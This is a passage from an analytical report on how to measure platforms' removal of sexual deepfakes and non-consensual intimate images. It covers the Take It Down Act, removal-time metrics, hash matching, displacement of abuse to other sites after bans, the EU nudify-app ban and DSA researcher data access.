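A single audit can't show whether a platform is getting better, so the EU repeated the same test for hate speech. In 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a voluntary code of conduct, promising to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. Organisations across the EU then spent several weeks at a time reporting posts they considered illegal and recording what the platforms did. The European Commission published the results of seven rounds between 2016 and 2022.

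Platforms removed 28% of the reported posts in the first round, 71% in 2020 and 64% in 2022. The share of reports they assessed within 24 hours rose from 40% to 90%, then fell to 64%. An observer who saw only the 2020 round would have missed both the earlier improvement and the later decline.

The 90% figure measures how fast platforms made decisions, not how fast they removed hate speech, because a platform that reviews a post within a day and leaves it up has still met the 24-hour target. The removal rate is hard to interpret because the organisations chose the posts and judged whether they were illegal. Platforms probably should have removed some of the posts they left up, while others reflected honest disagreements about the law.

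Platforms also knew about the exercise and could have given the organisations special treatment. So the organisations sent some reports through channels reserved for trusted flaggers and others through the forms ordinary users see. Comparing the two helps show whether ordinary users get the same service.

This method would be harder to use for sexual deepfakes, because an organisation that finds a nude image usually can't tell whether to report it. A helpline that already files requests for victims could instead record the dates and outcomes of real cases. Researchers then wouldn't need to invent women or argue about consent, but the data would cover only people who sought help.

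### What the Take It Down Act requires

The US Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, and its duties for platforms took effect a year later. Platforms must offer a clear way to request the removal of intimate images shared without consent, whether real or, in the Act's term, "digital forgeries". After a valid request, they have 48 hours to remove the image and any "known identical copies". According to guidance from the FTC (2026), which enforces these duties, the penalty is up to $53,088 per violation. If the FTC counted each ignored request as one violation, ignoring 25 could cost a platform about $1.3 million.

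Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* page lists four requirements for a valid request. The person depicted must sign it, identify where the image is, state in good faith that it appeared without consent, and give contact details. An authorised representative can also file it.

The Act doesn't cover everything a victim might want removed. It exempts email providers and services that mainly offer material they selected themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, points out in Techdirt (2026) that pictures of people in bikinis or lingerie technically fall outside the definition of an intimate image. The 48-hour deadline would therefore not apply to many of the sexualised images Grok produced in early 2026, although a platform could still remove them under its own rules.

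The Act requires no public reporting, but the FTC advises platforms to be ready to show that they comply, for example by giving each request a number and sending status updates. Platforms that follow this advice will have most of the records needed to calculate removal times, but outsiders won't see those records unless the company or the agency releases them.

### Compliance so far

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC reminded 15 companies, including Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties, according to its announcement that enforcement had begun (FTC, 2026). It also opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act. It was still inviting complaints in September (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026), but it doesn't appear to have published how many it has received or to have brought a case against a major platform.

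The agency has been more specific about nudify services, warning 12 companies that they appeared to be breaking the law because they offered no way to request removal. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) reports that federal authorities have also seized two deepfake sites' domains and obtained the first conviction under the Act's criminal provisions. NCOSE is a campaign group that lobbied for the law. These cases are evidence that the authorities are using the Act, but not that large platforms remove images on time.

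Indicator ran the closest thing to a compliance test. Its reporters looked for request forms on 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the deadline, they had found some way to report a sexual deepfake on every service except Apple's App Store. Some routes were hard to find or use. Bluesky placed the option under "Adult content" and required users to log in, and Snapchat's in-app menus had no option for deepfakes. Indicator also cites a review by Cornell Tech student Rachel Keels, which found that ads for paid removal services can push the official forms down in search results.

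A platform needs a removal form, but having one is weak evidence that it removes what people report. X had a form in 2024, when it removed none of the 25 images that Li and colleagues reported through it. Somebody would have to track requests to their outcome to find out whether the Act has changed this.

Some sites may ignore the law. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes a deepfake site that, as far as the researchers could tell, honours neither copyright notices nor Take It Down requests. Posts on the forum 4chan disappear within days anyway, so a request probably arrives too late to make much difference.

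### Will fast deadlines invite false claims?

Pfefferkorn argues that the Act gives platforms a strong reason to remove too much. A platform risks a fine if it wrongly leaves an image up, but the law protects it if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The Act gives the person who posted the lawful image no right of appeal and sets no penalty for false requests. Pfefferkorn worries especially about sex workers, trans people and political speech. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for victims of image abuse, also considers the removal process "highly susceptible to abuse", according to Harlan and colleagues. Its criticism deserves particular weight because it has every reason to want images removed quickly.

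Copyright claims offer some evidence that the danger is real. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, says in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that bad actors continue to exploit copyright notices and increasingly use AI. In the audit of X, researchers filed 25 copyright claims under made-up names with random addresses, and X accepted every claim and suspended the accounts. The researchers had a good reason for making the claims, but X didn't know that, so the same process might have worked just as fast for someone who wanted to silence a performer or a critic.

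Harlan and colleagues reply that leaving real abuse online does far more harm than temporarily removing a lawful image. They want platforms to remove a reported image at once, check the claim afterwards, and restore the image if the claim was wrong. Their argument is persuasive for an image that only the person shown is likely to report, but less so for pictures a performer relies on for income or a political image reported just before an election, because even a short removal can do lasting damage. It also depends on platforms offering a working appeal, which the Act leaves up to them.

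Meta's figures suggest appeals are worth having. According to Harlan and colleagues, users appealed 894,000 of Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity in the last quarter of 2025, and Meta later restored 750,000 of the items. These figures cover every kind of nudity decision, and people with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so they don't give an error rate for intimate image reports. But they show that a platform can make and reverse hundreds of thousands of mistakes about nudity.

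The disagreement depends largely on how many requests are false and how long wrongly removed images stay down. Existing figures don't settle either question. Reddit received 137,536 reports of non-consensual intimate media in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7% of them. The rest could include false claims, repeated reports of the same image, and real abuse that Reddit failed to recognise. X disclosed 76,392 reports of non-consensual nudity for the second half of 2024, but that total doesn't show how many were justified.

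Pfefferkorn wants platforms to publish how many Take It Down requests they receive, what share they reject, how long removal takes and how many removals they reverse. She also asks for the number of different people behind the requests, since one victim may have to report hundreds of copies. Platforms should also say how they count cases that fit more than one category. A teenager's nude selfie, for example, could appear in the figures for child abuse, copyright, Take It Down requests or breaches of the platform's own rules.

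### How to measure removal time

Li and colleagues suggest benchmarks for removal, similar to emergency services' response-time targets. Such a benchmark would have to define when the clock starts. In the earlier example of the former classmate, removal took 48 hours from her report but six days from the post. The clock could also start when the platform accepts the report as valid. The Act's 48 hours run from a valid request, so a platform that asks for more details could start counting later than the victim would.

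Suppose ten people report images of themselves. The platform removes eight of the images, after 2, 4, 6, 10, 20, 30, 60 and 100 hours. The other two are still up three weeks later.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean time, removed images only | 29 hours |
| Median time, removed images only | 15 hours |
| Median time, all ten images | 25 hours |
| Removed within 48 hours, as a share of removed images | 75% |
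| Removed within 48 hours, as a share of all ten | 60% |
| Still up after three weeks | 20% |

Two of the ten removal times are still unknown, so nobody can calculate a mean for all ten. The median is still available because it requires only that those two times be longer than the ones in the middle.

The platform could make its record look much better without removing anything sooner. Suppose it had asked for more details about the two slowest removals and restarted the clock when the replies came, 30 and 70 hours after the original reports. It would then have recorded each removal as taking 30 hours. If it also classified the two remaining requests as invalid, it could report that it had met the 48-hour deadline for every valid request. The victims would still have had only six of the ten images removed within 48 hours of reporting them.

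If the audit on X had left out images that stayed up, its figures would have excluded the whole nudity group, and readers would have missed the main result.

A median summarizes the typical case reasonably well, and some companies already publish one for other purposes. Automattic's *Government Information Requests* gives the median hours it took to handle requests from EU governments. But a median can stay the same while the slowest cases get much worse. In the example, the two remaining images could stay up for a month or for ten years without changing the median. Platforms should therefore also publish the share of reported images still up after 48 hours, a week and a month. Germany's former NetzDG law required platforms to report similar time bands, though only for complaints that led to removal.

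Reports of removal times also need view counts. If the eight removed images in the example had 100 views each and the other two had 10,000 each, those two would account for 96% of all views. Speed matters most at the beginning. Li and colleagues cite research in which attention to online content peaked within 30 hours, so a platform can meet a 48-hour deadline after most of the audience has seen the image. Counting views before and after the report separately would help, because the first count reflects how well the platform finds abuse without help and the second reflects how quickly it responds.

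Testers also need to use a different account to check whether a reported post was removed. TikTok and X say they hide a reported post from the feed of the person who reported it, which a victim or a careless researcher could easily mistake for removal.

### Copies, edits and new versions

Removing one post may leave the same picture online elsewhere. In trial runs before their audit, Li and colleagues posted duplicates on X and reported one of them for copyright infringement. The other copy stayed up, even when the same account had posted both, so a victim would have had to find and report every copy.

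The Take It Down Act should improve on this because it covers known identical copies. According to the law firm ZwillGen, platforms must remove the copies they can identify with reasonable efforts. The effect depends on what counts as "identical" and how hard the platform looks. Tech Policy Press warns that ambiguities in the law give companies wide latitude over what counts as compliance.

The type of hash matters because an exact hash, unlike a perceptual one, changes completely if somebody alters a single pixel. The table shows which reposts of the picture of the former classmate from the earlier example each type would normally catch.

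| What somebody posts | Exact hash | Perceptual hash | Is it an identical copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same file | Match | Match | Yes |
| A resized or slightly cropped version | No match | Usually a match | Debatable |
| A heavily edited version | No match | Often no match | Probably not |
| A new nude made from the same clothed photo | No match | No match | No |

A platform could therefore follow a narrow reading of the law with exact hashes and still let someone repost a slightly cropped copy. Perceptual hashes would catch most such copies but would also produce some false matches. Neither kind of hash helps with the last row, because the man in the example can use the nudify service again and get a different image in minutes. His classmate would then have to find it and file a new request. Pfefferkorn acknowledges that victims may struggle to keep up, but sees no other reliable way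 for a platform to learn that a particular image is non-consensual.

Shared hash lists can spare victims from reporting the same image to every company. Meta has said it will add the hashes of non-consensual images it removes to StopNCII, so that other participating companies can block the same images. The FTC has advised platforms to consider doing the same. Ofcom, the UK regulator, recommended in May 2026 that companies use StopNCII, but participation is still voluntary.

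StopNCII also has technical limits, according to a summary by Harlan and colleagues that StopNCII's staff checked. Screenshots and AI-altered versions may each need a separate hash, and an edited video won't match the original's hash. Creating a hash requires a copy of the image, so someone who has only heard that there is a deepfake of her in a private chat can't register it. StopNCII can't search encrypted messages for it either.

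To judge how well the list works, outsiders would need to know how many uploads matched it, how many of those each company blocked before anyone saw them, and how many matches were wrong. StopNCII's count of registered images doesn't measure any of these. Wrong matches matter because a shared list can spread one platform's mistake to many others. Harlan and colleagues want companies to publish how much verified NCII they remove through hash matching and to have a process for catching mistaken matches.

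Researchers could extend the audit of X to test whether platforms block re-uploads. After a platform removed a reported image of an invented person, they would post the same file again, then a cropped copy, then a newly generated image of the same face, and record how often the platform blocked each. They would have to report the original under the platform's own rules, because a Take It Down request would require them to sign a false statement on behalf of someone who doesn't exist.

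## Does removed abuse move to other sites?

When a platform removes a sexual deepfake, the person who posted it usually still has the file and can post it somewhere else. Action by a court or government can also displace abuse. People may move to another public site with weaker rules, or to a private channel, such as a closed chat group, where outsiders can't count anything. They may also change their tools or format. Someone whose usual image generator starts blocking requests to undress people can run an open model at home, and someone whose still images keep triggering a filter can try video.

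### Why one platform's figures can't reveal it

Suppose people try to post 1,000 sexual deepfakes a month on a large platform. In June its tools block 400 of them at upload, and the other 600 get 500 views each. In July a better classifier blocks 900. Users post 400 of the 500 additional blocked deepfakes on a small forum instead, where each gets 600 views.

| | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Images the platform blocks | 400 | 900 |
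| Views on the platform | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| Views of the displaced images on the forum | 0 | 240,000 |
| Total views | 300,000 | 290,000 |

The platform could truthfully report that it more than doubled its removals and cut views of sexual deepfakes by 83%, but total exposure fell by only 3%. If all the blocked users had given up, total exposure would have fallen by 83%, and the platform's figures would have been the same.

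The forum's own figures would rarely supply the missing data. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored* that most of the harm from sexual deepfakes occurs on small, often offshore sites, which the DSA's strictest duties don't cover.

### What happened after Reddit banned hateful forums

The best evidence on displacement comes from hate speech, because researchers could obtain nearly every public post on Reddit. In 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, a forum with over 150,000 subscribers that mocked overweight people, and a smaller racist forum. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can’t Stay Here*, followed 22,211 users of r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 of the racist forum. They paired each with a user of similar forums whose account had about the same age, score and number of posts. They then counted hateful words typical of the banned forums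 and used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of the ban = change among users of the banned forums − change among the paired users

The subtraction removes trends that affected everyone, such as a drop in activity across Reddit that summer after a dispute with its moderators.

About 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate users stopped posting, compared with 10% of the users they were paired with. The gap in hateful words between the two groups shrank by 91%, and for the racist forum it shrank by 81%. Hate speech did not change significantly in the other Reddit forums that received an influx of these users. The ban worked for Reddit, but Chandrasekharan and colleagues doubt that it made the internet as a whole less hateful. On Voat, a rival site, they found 1,536 accounts with the same names as r/fatpeoplehate users, equivalent to about 7% of the group they had followed, and the replacement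 forums there carried on as before. The share who moved was probably higher, since some people would have picked new names.

Some of the fall on Reddit may also come from how the study measured it. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, object that earlier studies included comments from inside the banned forums, which disappear when a forum closes even if its users behave the same elsewhere. Their own study covered about 2,000 forums that Reddit banned in June 2020 and looked only at what the affected users wrote in the rest of Reddit. Slurs there fell by about 20%, a much smaller drop than in the earlier study.

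Di Lizia and Shevchenko also checked whether the banned communities had regrouped on Reddit. If they had, their former members should have replied to each other more often. They did, but only for about a week. Former members were also no more likely than other users to leave Reddit, but Reddit data can't show whether those who stayed also posted hatred on other sites.

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two communities that set up their own websites when Reddit acted against them: r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. The researchers compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it, fitting a straight line to each period and measuring the jump between the lines.

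Daily posts fell 55% from their earlier average among the Trump supporters and 73% among the incels, and fewer newcomers joined either group. The researchers matched accounts with identical usernames on Reddit and the new sites, 8,651 from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, and they posted less after the move. The average member of each new site still posted more than the average member had on Reddit, but this may be because the more active members moved, not because the ban made people post more.

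However, the Trump supporters became more extreme. Among posts that mentioned their favourite targets, such as "leftists", the share that an automated tool rated as toxic rose by 42%. The toxic share also rose by about a third among the matched users, so the increase wasn't only because the angriest people moved. The incels' posts showed no significant change in toxicity.

A smaller, angrier group may still produce less abuse in total. If posts about those targets fell by 55%, like posts in general, and the toxic share rose by 42%, the number of toxic posts would fall to 64% of its earlier level (0.45 × 1.42). Harm may not have fallen too, because a small group may organise harassment more effectively on a site with no outside moderators. The study also covered only one destination for each community, and some incels reportedly moved to another Reddit forum instead.

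### After MrDeepFakes closed

Sexual deepfakes have also moved from one site to another. MrDeepFakes, which became one of the largest sites for them, opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018. It closed on 5 May 2025, saying a "critical service provider" had permanently cut it off. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act.

Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro looked for the effect on three other sites in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. The three were the request board of 4chan and two pornographic sites that the researchers call A and B. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without the closure and the new law, they used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site:

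expected posts in week t = w₁ × (posts in section 1) + w₂ × (posts in section 2) + …

The weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. The researchers choose them so that the mix follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the closure. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect.

| Section | Average weekly gap in posts | Rank in placebo test |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
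| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

In the placebo test, the researchers treat each of the other sections in turn as if the closure had affected it, and measure how far it diverges from its own synthetic control. If the deepfake section diverges most out of 27, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. On 4chan there were only ten sections to compare, so even the largest divergence would have a 10% probability of happening by chance.

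The study is good evidence that sexual deepfakes didn't become rarer on these sites, but weaker evidence that the additional posts came from MrDeepFakes, because the researchers didn't track individual users between sites. Site A began growing in mid-March, before both the closure and the House vote, at about the time of a compliance deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act. 4chan was offline for eleven days in April, which makes its before-and-after comparison less reliable.

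The increase also looks too large for displacement alone. Over seven years MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors, or roughly 130 posts a week. Site A gained more than five times that many posts a week. It also gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, or some 2,600 over 23 weeks, though a few of them may have paused and returned. Even if all 1,880 MrDeepFakes contributors had moved to Site A, they couldn't account for the whole increase in contributors. Better AI tools may explain part of the growth. The synthetic control wouldn't remove their effect, because a new generator increases the supply of deepfakes but not of ordinary pornography.

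The victims may differ between sites too. Of 1,000 opening posts sampled from 4chan's request board, 86% asked for synthetic sexual imagery, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates. MrDeepFakes was best known for imagery of celebrities. A count of posts doesn't separate these groups, so it can't show whether closing a site shifts abuse from one to the other.

US authorities closed two more sites in June 2026, seizing CFake.com and SOCFake.com under forfeiture powers in the Take It Down Act (Malwarebytes, *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds*, 2026). According to TechSpot, the Justice Department put the number of forgeries on the sites in the thousands, while the US Attorney's Office for New Jersey put it in the hundreds of thousands. Because the original number is so uncertain, nobody could calculate what share of the material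 reappeared elsewhere.

### Search results that outlast the sites

Agora Digital, a Berlin think tank, has examined what remains online after a site is seized. Shultz (2026) reports its first audit in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*. In July, Shultz searched Google for the names of 5,872 members of the EU's national parliaments on 160 domains known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women. The search linked 138 women and nine men to such material, or one woman in fourteen and one man in five hundred. As a check, Shultz also searched for 100 invented names. Seven matched real adult performers, so a name alone is weak evidence, and somebody has to inspect each result.

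In late September, more than a month after CFake was seized, Shultz and colleagues searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 domains. They found 47 search records from CFake, which appeared in the results for ten members. Results from domains that New York prosecutors had seized more recently also appeared for ten members.

These leftover results aren't displacement, because the pages they link to are gone. They can still hurt the woman concerned, because anyone who searches for her name sees it connected with pornography. A researcher who counts search results without checking the pages would wrongly conclude that the seizure had achieved nothing. Shultz and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting results from seized domains separately. They want search engines to delete such results automatically.

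The second audit's headline figure is 50 members, including one in six of the women, "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. Only eight, all women, had a manipulated sexual image online at the time. Another category, covering 22 members, consists of "gateway" pages, which put a politician's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudify app. These pages don't host deepfakes; visitors make them with the app and may never post them.

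If enforcement pushes site owners from hosting images to running gateway pages, outsiders will be able to find fewer deepfakes, but people may still make as many. Shultz believes that deepfake makers have moved "into the shadows" since the closures. That is plausible, but the audits can't confirm it. They covered only public pages, and they used different politicians and lists of domains, so their results can't establish a trend.

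The evidence on national laws is also mixed. The July audit found that exposure was no lower in countries with laws specifically against deepfakes. Shultz's preliminary study of eight democracies, also called *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, had found that legislators in countries with explicit laws were less likely to appear in deepfakes, but it covered about 2,200 legislators and only two dozen domains. Neither comparison tests displacement well, because a person who makes a deepfake of a French minister may live in a country where French law does not apply.

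### The companies behind the sites

A closed site can reopen only if somebody supplies it with a domain name, hosting and other services. In *The Backbone of Abuse*, Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale examined who those suppliers are. Cole (2026) describes the study in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*. The researchers collected 400 web addresses through keyword searches and Google Alerts over six weeks in February and March 2026, and found that 88 were actively hosting non-consensual intimate imagery, mostly of famous women. The study doesn't measure how many sites survive enforcement, because some of the other 312 addresses may have been irrelevant search results rather than closed deepfake sites.

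Five companies were the main suppliers to these sites. Cloudflare provided the most services, including hosting and content delivery. Google provided security certificates and advertising space, Namecheap registered domains, WordPress supplied page-management software, and Proton ran email. Google told Cole that it couldn't investigate without the list of sites. A WordPress spokesperson said WordPress is open-source software, not a host, but Farid replied that the related service WordPress.com does host sites.

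Shared suppliers could make displacement harder, because one company's decision can affect many sites at once, and losing a single supplier was enough to close MrDeepFakes. But site owners can switch suppliers. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) describes how technical infrastructure and complex payment systems help operators evade enforcement. When card companies stop serving a site, it can switch to cryptocurrency. Nobody has measured how many of the 88 sites would return, or how quickly, if one of the five suppliers dropped them.

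### How to measure displacement properly

Researchers would need to start with a panel, a fixed list of sites measured the same way every week for several months before and after an action. The panel should include large platforms, small forums, nudify services and gateway pages. Researchers would also need a way to add new sites. MrDeepFakes didn't exist when Reddit banned its deepfakes forum, so a panel chosen before that ban would have missed the most important destination. Morgan and her colleagues ran a keyword search once, and repeating it every month would catch many new sites.

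With a panel in place, researchers can estimate how much of the abuse moved:

displaced share = rise on other sites above the expected level / fall on the target site below the expected level

Suppose a site with 1,000 abusive posts a week closes, and weekly posts on the other sites rise to 5,600 instead of the 5,000 researchers expected. The displaced share is 60%, and the total has fallen by 400 posts a week. A share far above 100%, which the MrDeepFakes figures would give, suggests that something besides displacement is driving the growth.

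The expected level of abuse has to come from a comparison group, which displacement makes hard to choose. Suppose a platform's ban cuts abuse there by 100 posts a week, and 50 of those posts move to a second platform. A researcher who uses the second platform as the comparison would add its 50-post rise to the 100-post fall and report that the ban prevented 150 posts, when it prevented only 50. The comparison group must therefore be content that displaced users are unlikely to switch to, such as other kinds of pornography on the same sites.

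To confirm that abuse moved rather than grew separately on another site, researchers need to recognise the same people or pictures on both. Matching usernames is the easiest method, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could match only about 20% of users on the Trump supporters' new site and 13% on the incels'. Shared hashes would identify pictures that reappear, but not new ones made from the same photograph. Computing a hash also means handling the image, and both the study of MrDeepFakes and Agora Digital's audits deliberately avoided downloading any. Companies that already use StopNCII's hash list could track reappearing pictures more safely and publish how often one blocked on one service turns up on another.

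Even a good panel can give misleading results. A powerful new image generator may come out in the same month as a ban. Users may change how they tag their posts, which Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro couldn't rule out on Site B. Google may demote a site in its results, so that a search-based audit finds less even though the site is just as busy. Forums may start requiring a login, which would make it look as if abuse had stopped when it had only moved out of view. Studying several closures at different times would help, because the same coincidence is unlikely to happen each time.

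### The EU's ban on nudify apps as a test

A large natural experiment began on 2 December 2026, when the EU's AI Act started prohibiting AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The European Commission announced the start in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Providers can't put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against these uses, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

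The ban applies to the tools, so the test should start with them. Indicator has reviewed 85 nudify websites, which would make a good set to test. Every week, testers could try each site from internet connections in the EU and, say, Canada, and record whether it loads, lets them register and accepts payment. Suppose 80 of the 85 worked from both places before the ban, and a few months later 30 worked from the EU and 76 from Canada. That would be a drop of 50 in the EU and four in Canada, so the ban probably made about 46 sites unavailable to Europeans.

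However, a site's availability doesn't show how many people use it, because blocked users can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN). Site B's administrators already tell users to get round the UK's age checks this way. People can also switch to general image editors, downloaded models or services that open after the ban, so the panel should cover those as well. It should also track videos as well as still images, because Indicator found that a growing number of nudify services turn a single photograph into a short explicit video.

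The number of new victims matters most and is the hardest to measure. Researchers could repeat Agora Digital's audits with the same names and domains, adding politicians from outside the EU for comparison. They would have to count only pages that appeared after the ban, since old ones can stay up for years. Even a ban that stopped every European from using these tools wouldn't protect European politicians from people abroad, so surveys of teenagers inside and outside the EU would be a better measure. People who make nudified pictures of classmates mostly live near them.

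It is too late to collect new data from before the ban. Indicator's review and Agora Digital's two audits provide a partial baseline. But the ban was publicly known by October, when Shultz and colleagues were already calling for its full enforcement, and some services may have left the EU market early. The grace period for marking AI output also ended on 2 December, so a change that month in the number of marked images may be unrelated to the nudification ban.

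A study that covers only the first few weeks after a site closes could easily reach the wrong conclusion. After MrDeepFakes closed, AI-generated posts on Site B dipped slightly until mid-June and then climbed steeply for a month. A study that ended in early June would have found only the dip and counted it as a small success.

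## What data can outsiders obtain, and what does each measure need?

Measuring displacement requires matching records from several sites. Most other measures need records from only one platform, but the platform usually does not share them. These records include the posts it removed, the scores its classifiers gave, and the number of views a post had before it was removed. EU law now lets researchers request such data, but by mid-September 2026 regulators had not approved any requests.

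### The two routes in EU law

Under Article 40(12) of the DSA, researchers can apply directly to a very large platform for public data, meaning what people can already see on it. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and request only what they need to study "systemic risks". This is the DSA's term for dangers such as the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to elections. Both academics and researchers at non-profit organisations can qualify. Platforms must provide the data without undue delay, and in real time if that is technically possible.

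Article 40(4) covers non-public data. Researchers have been able to use it since 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules (a delegated act) came into force. They must meet the same conditions, belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge. A national regulator then decides whether to approve them as vetted researchers. They may study how well a platform's safeguards work, so a project to measure a deepfake detector's recall should qualify. The Weizenbaum Institute explains that applicants can live anywhere, as long as they study risks in the EU.

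Both routes apply only to very large platforms and search engines. The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Neither route covers small deepfake forums or most nudify services.

### An application, step by step

Suppose a university researcher wants to know what share of sexual deepfakes Instagram's tools catch. Her application would go through these stages:

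1. She checks whether public data would be enough, which the Irish regulator requires, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. She also consults Meta's data catalogue, a list of the data researchers can request. The catalogue need not be complete, and she may ask for data that isn't in it.
2. She applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator in her own country or to the one in Ireland, where Meta has its EU base. She has to justify each kind of data and the period it covers, and explain how she will protect it.
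3. If she applies at home, her regulator forwards the application with an initial assessment. Ireland makes the decision.
4. Within 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons for the delay, the Irish regulator either refuses or sends Meta a "reasoned request" for the data. The request also sets the terms of access. Meta might transfer the data to her, or she might have to analyse it in a secure environment without taking a copy.
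5. Meta can ask for changes, for example because the data doesn't exist or is encrypted. Commercial secrecy isn't an automatic ground for refusal, but it can lead to stricter security. Meta can also propose mediation, which doesn't bind the regulator. Mondaq describes a further option, an appeal under Irish broadcasting law.
6. Once the terms are settled, she signs any agreements and starts work. The regulator publishes an overview of the request.

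The second step is hard because outsiders don't know what a platform records. In a conference talk, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial, according to notes published in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). If the researcher asks for every classifier score and Meta has stored only the high ones, Meta can truthfully reply that the rest don't exist.

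In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their failed application for non-public TikTok data, including reported posts and internal moderation guidelines, to study paid political content. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received a refusal on 19 February. The application had failed five of seven criteria. Although they worked full time at universities, they hadn't proved that they qualified as vetted researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language. The regulator also wanted more information about their independence from commercial interests, their data security, the data and periods they had chosen, and what they would publish.

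Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame for the refusal. They wrote something like a grant application, but the procedure requires a legal case that could hold up in court. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start, which will favour large universities. The reasons they list concern how they made their case, so the refusal doesn't establish that researchers can't obtain reported posts, which a study of removal times would need.

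Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) cites a Commission official as saying that no researcher had obtained access by then. Weller said in her talk on 16 September that regulators still hadn't approved any applications.

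A delay of more than ten months is long for research on deepfake tools, because a platform may replace a tool before a researcher can measure its recall. YouTube's likeness detection, for example, gained voice matching and the ability to block matches in about two months. Some delay is normal for a new procedure, and the early applicants had little guidance.

### What research interfaces leave out

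Public data is easier to get, but it omits much of what a test of moderation needs. Platforms mostly provide it through research interfaces, which let approved researchers search posts and retrieve information about them. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) compared the data from two of these interfaces with what ordinary users receive.

Bekavac and Mayer set up an automated account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and another on TikTok around the 2025 German election. The accounts scrolled through recommended posts for over 200 hours, and software saved everything the platforms sent to the browser. They then looked for the same posts, more than 4,000 in all, in the platforms' research interfaces.

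They report that researchers could access about 50% of the Instagram posts and 75% of the TikTok posts. The Instagram figure is out of date because Meta then gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the minimum to 100, which would include 97.5% of the same posts. Many of the missing TikTok posts had probably left the platform, since 23% of the TikTok posts in the sample were no longer online by early March 2025.

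The interfaces also leave out information about the posts they include. Instagram sent 236 data fields to the browser for one post. Meta's research interface offered 100 of them, and a simpler version for browsing offered 14. Many of the missing fields seem to record Meta's own decisions, such as content warnings, fact-checks, reduced distribution and signs of AI-generated content. Bekavac and Mayer inferred this from the fields' names, because Meta doesn't document them. They also note that some fields aren't useful for research, so the share of missing fields is a poor measure of how much information researchers lose.

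The AI signals are few but important. Without them, a researcher can retrieve a thousand deepfakes through the official interface and still not know how many had a label. Rijsbosch and colleagues scraped their posts for this reason.

Removed posts are an even bigger gap, because they disappear from the interfaces and researchers must delete any copies they have already collected. Meta sends researchers lists of posts that are no longer available, and TikTok requires them to refresh their data at least every 30 days. Neither company gives the reason a post disappeared, so researchers can't tell whether a moderator removed it or the user took it down.

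In Bekavac and Mayer's TikTok sample, 54% of political posts were still online at the last check, compared with 79% of other posts. TikTok may have removed more of the political ones, but campaigns may also have deleted their own videos after the election. At each check, about a third or more of the missing posts had passed 100,000 plays before they disappeared.

A new TikTok video can take up to 48 hours to reach the research interface, so short-lived posts may never appear there. If someone uploads a fake investment endorsement on Monday morning and TikTok removes it on Tuesday evening, a researcher who relies on the interface may never learn that it existed, even if it got 200,000 views. View counts can also be up to ten days old. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week, and hourly checks on six posts would use up that allowance at one query per check. Stories and live streams aren't available,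 and Meta excludes age-restricted posts, which could include sexual deepfakes.

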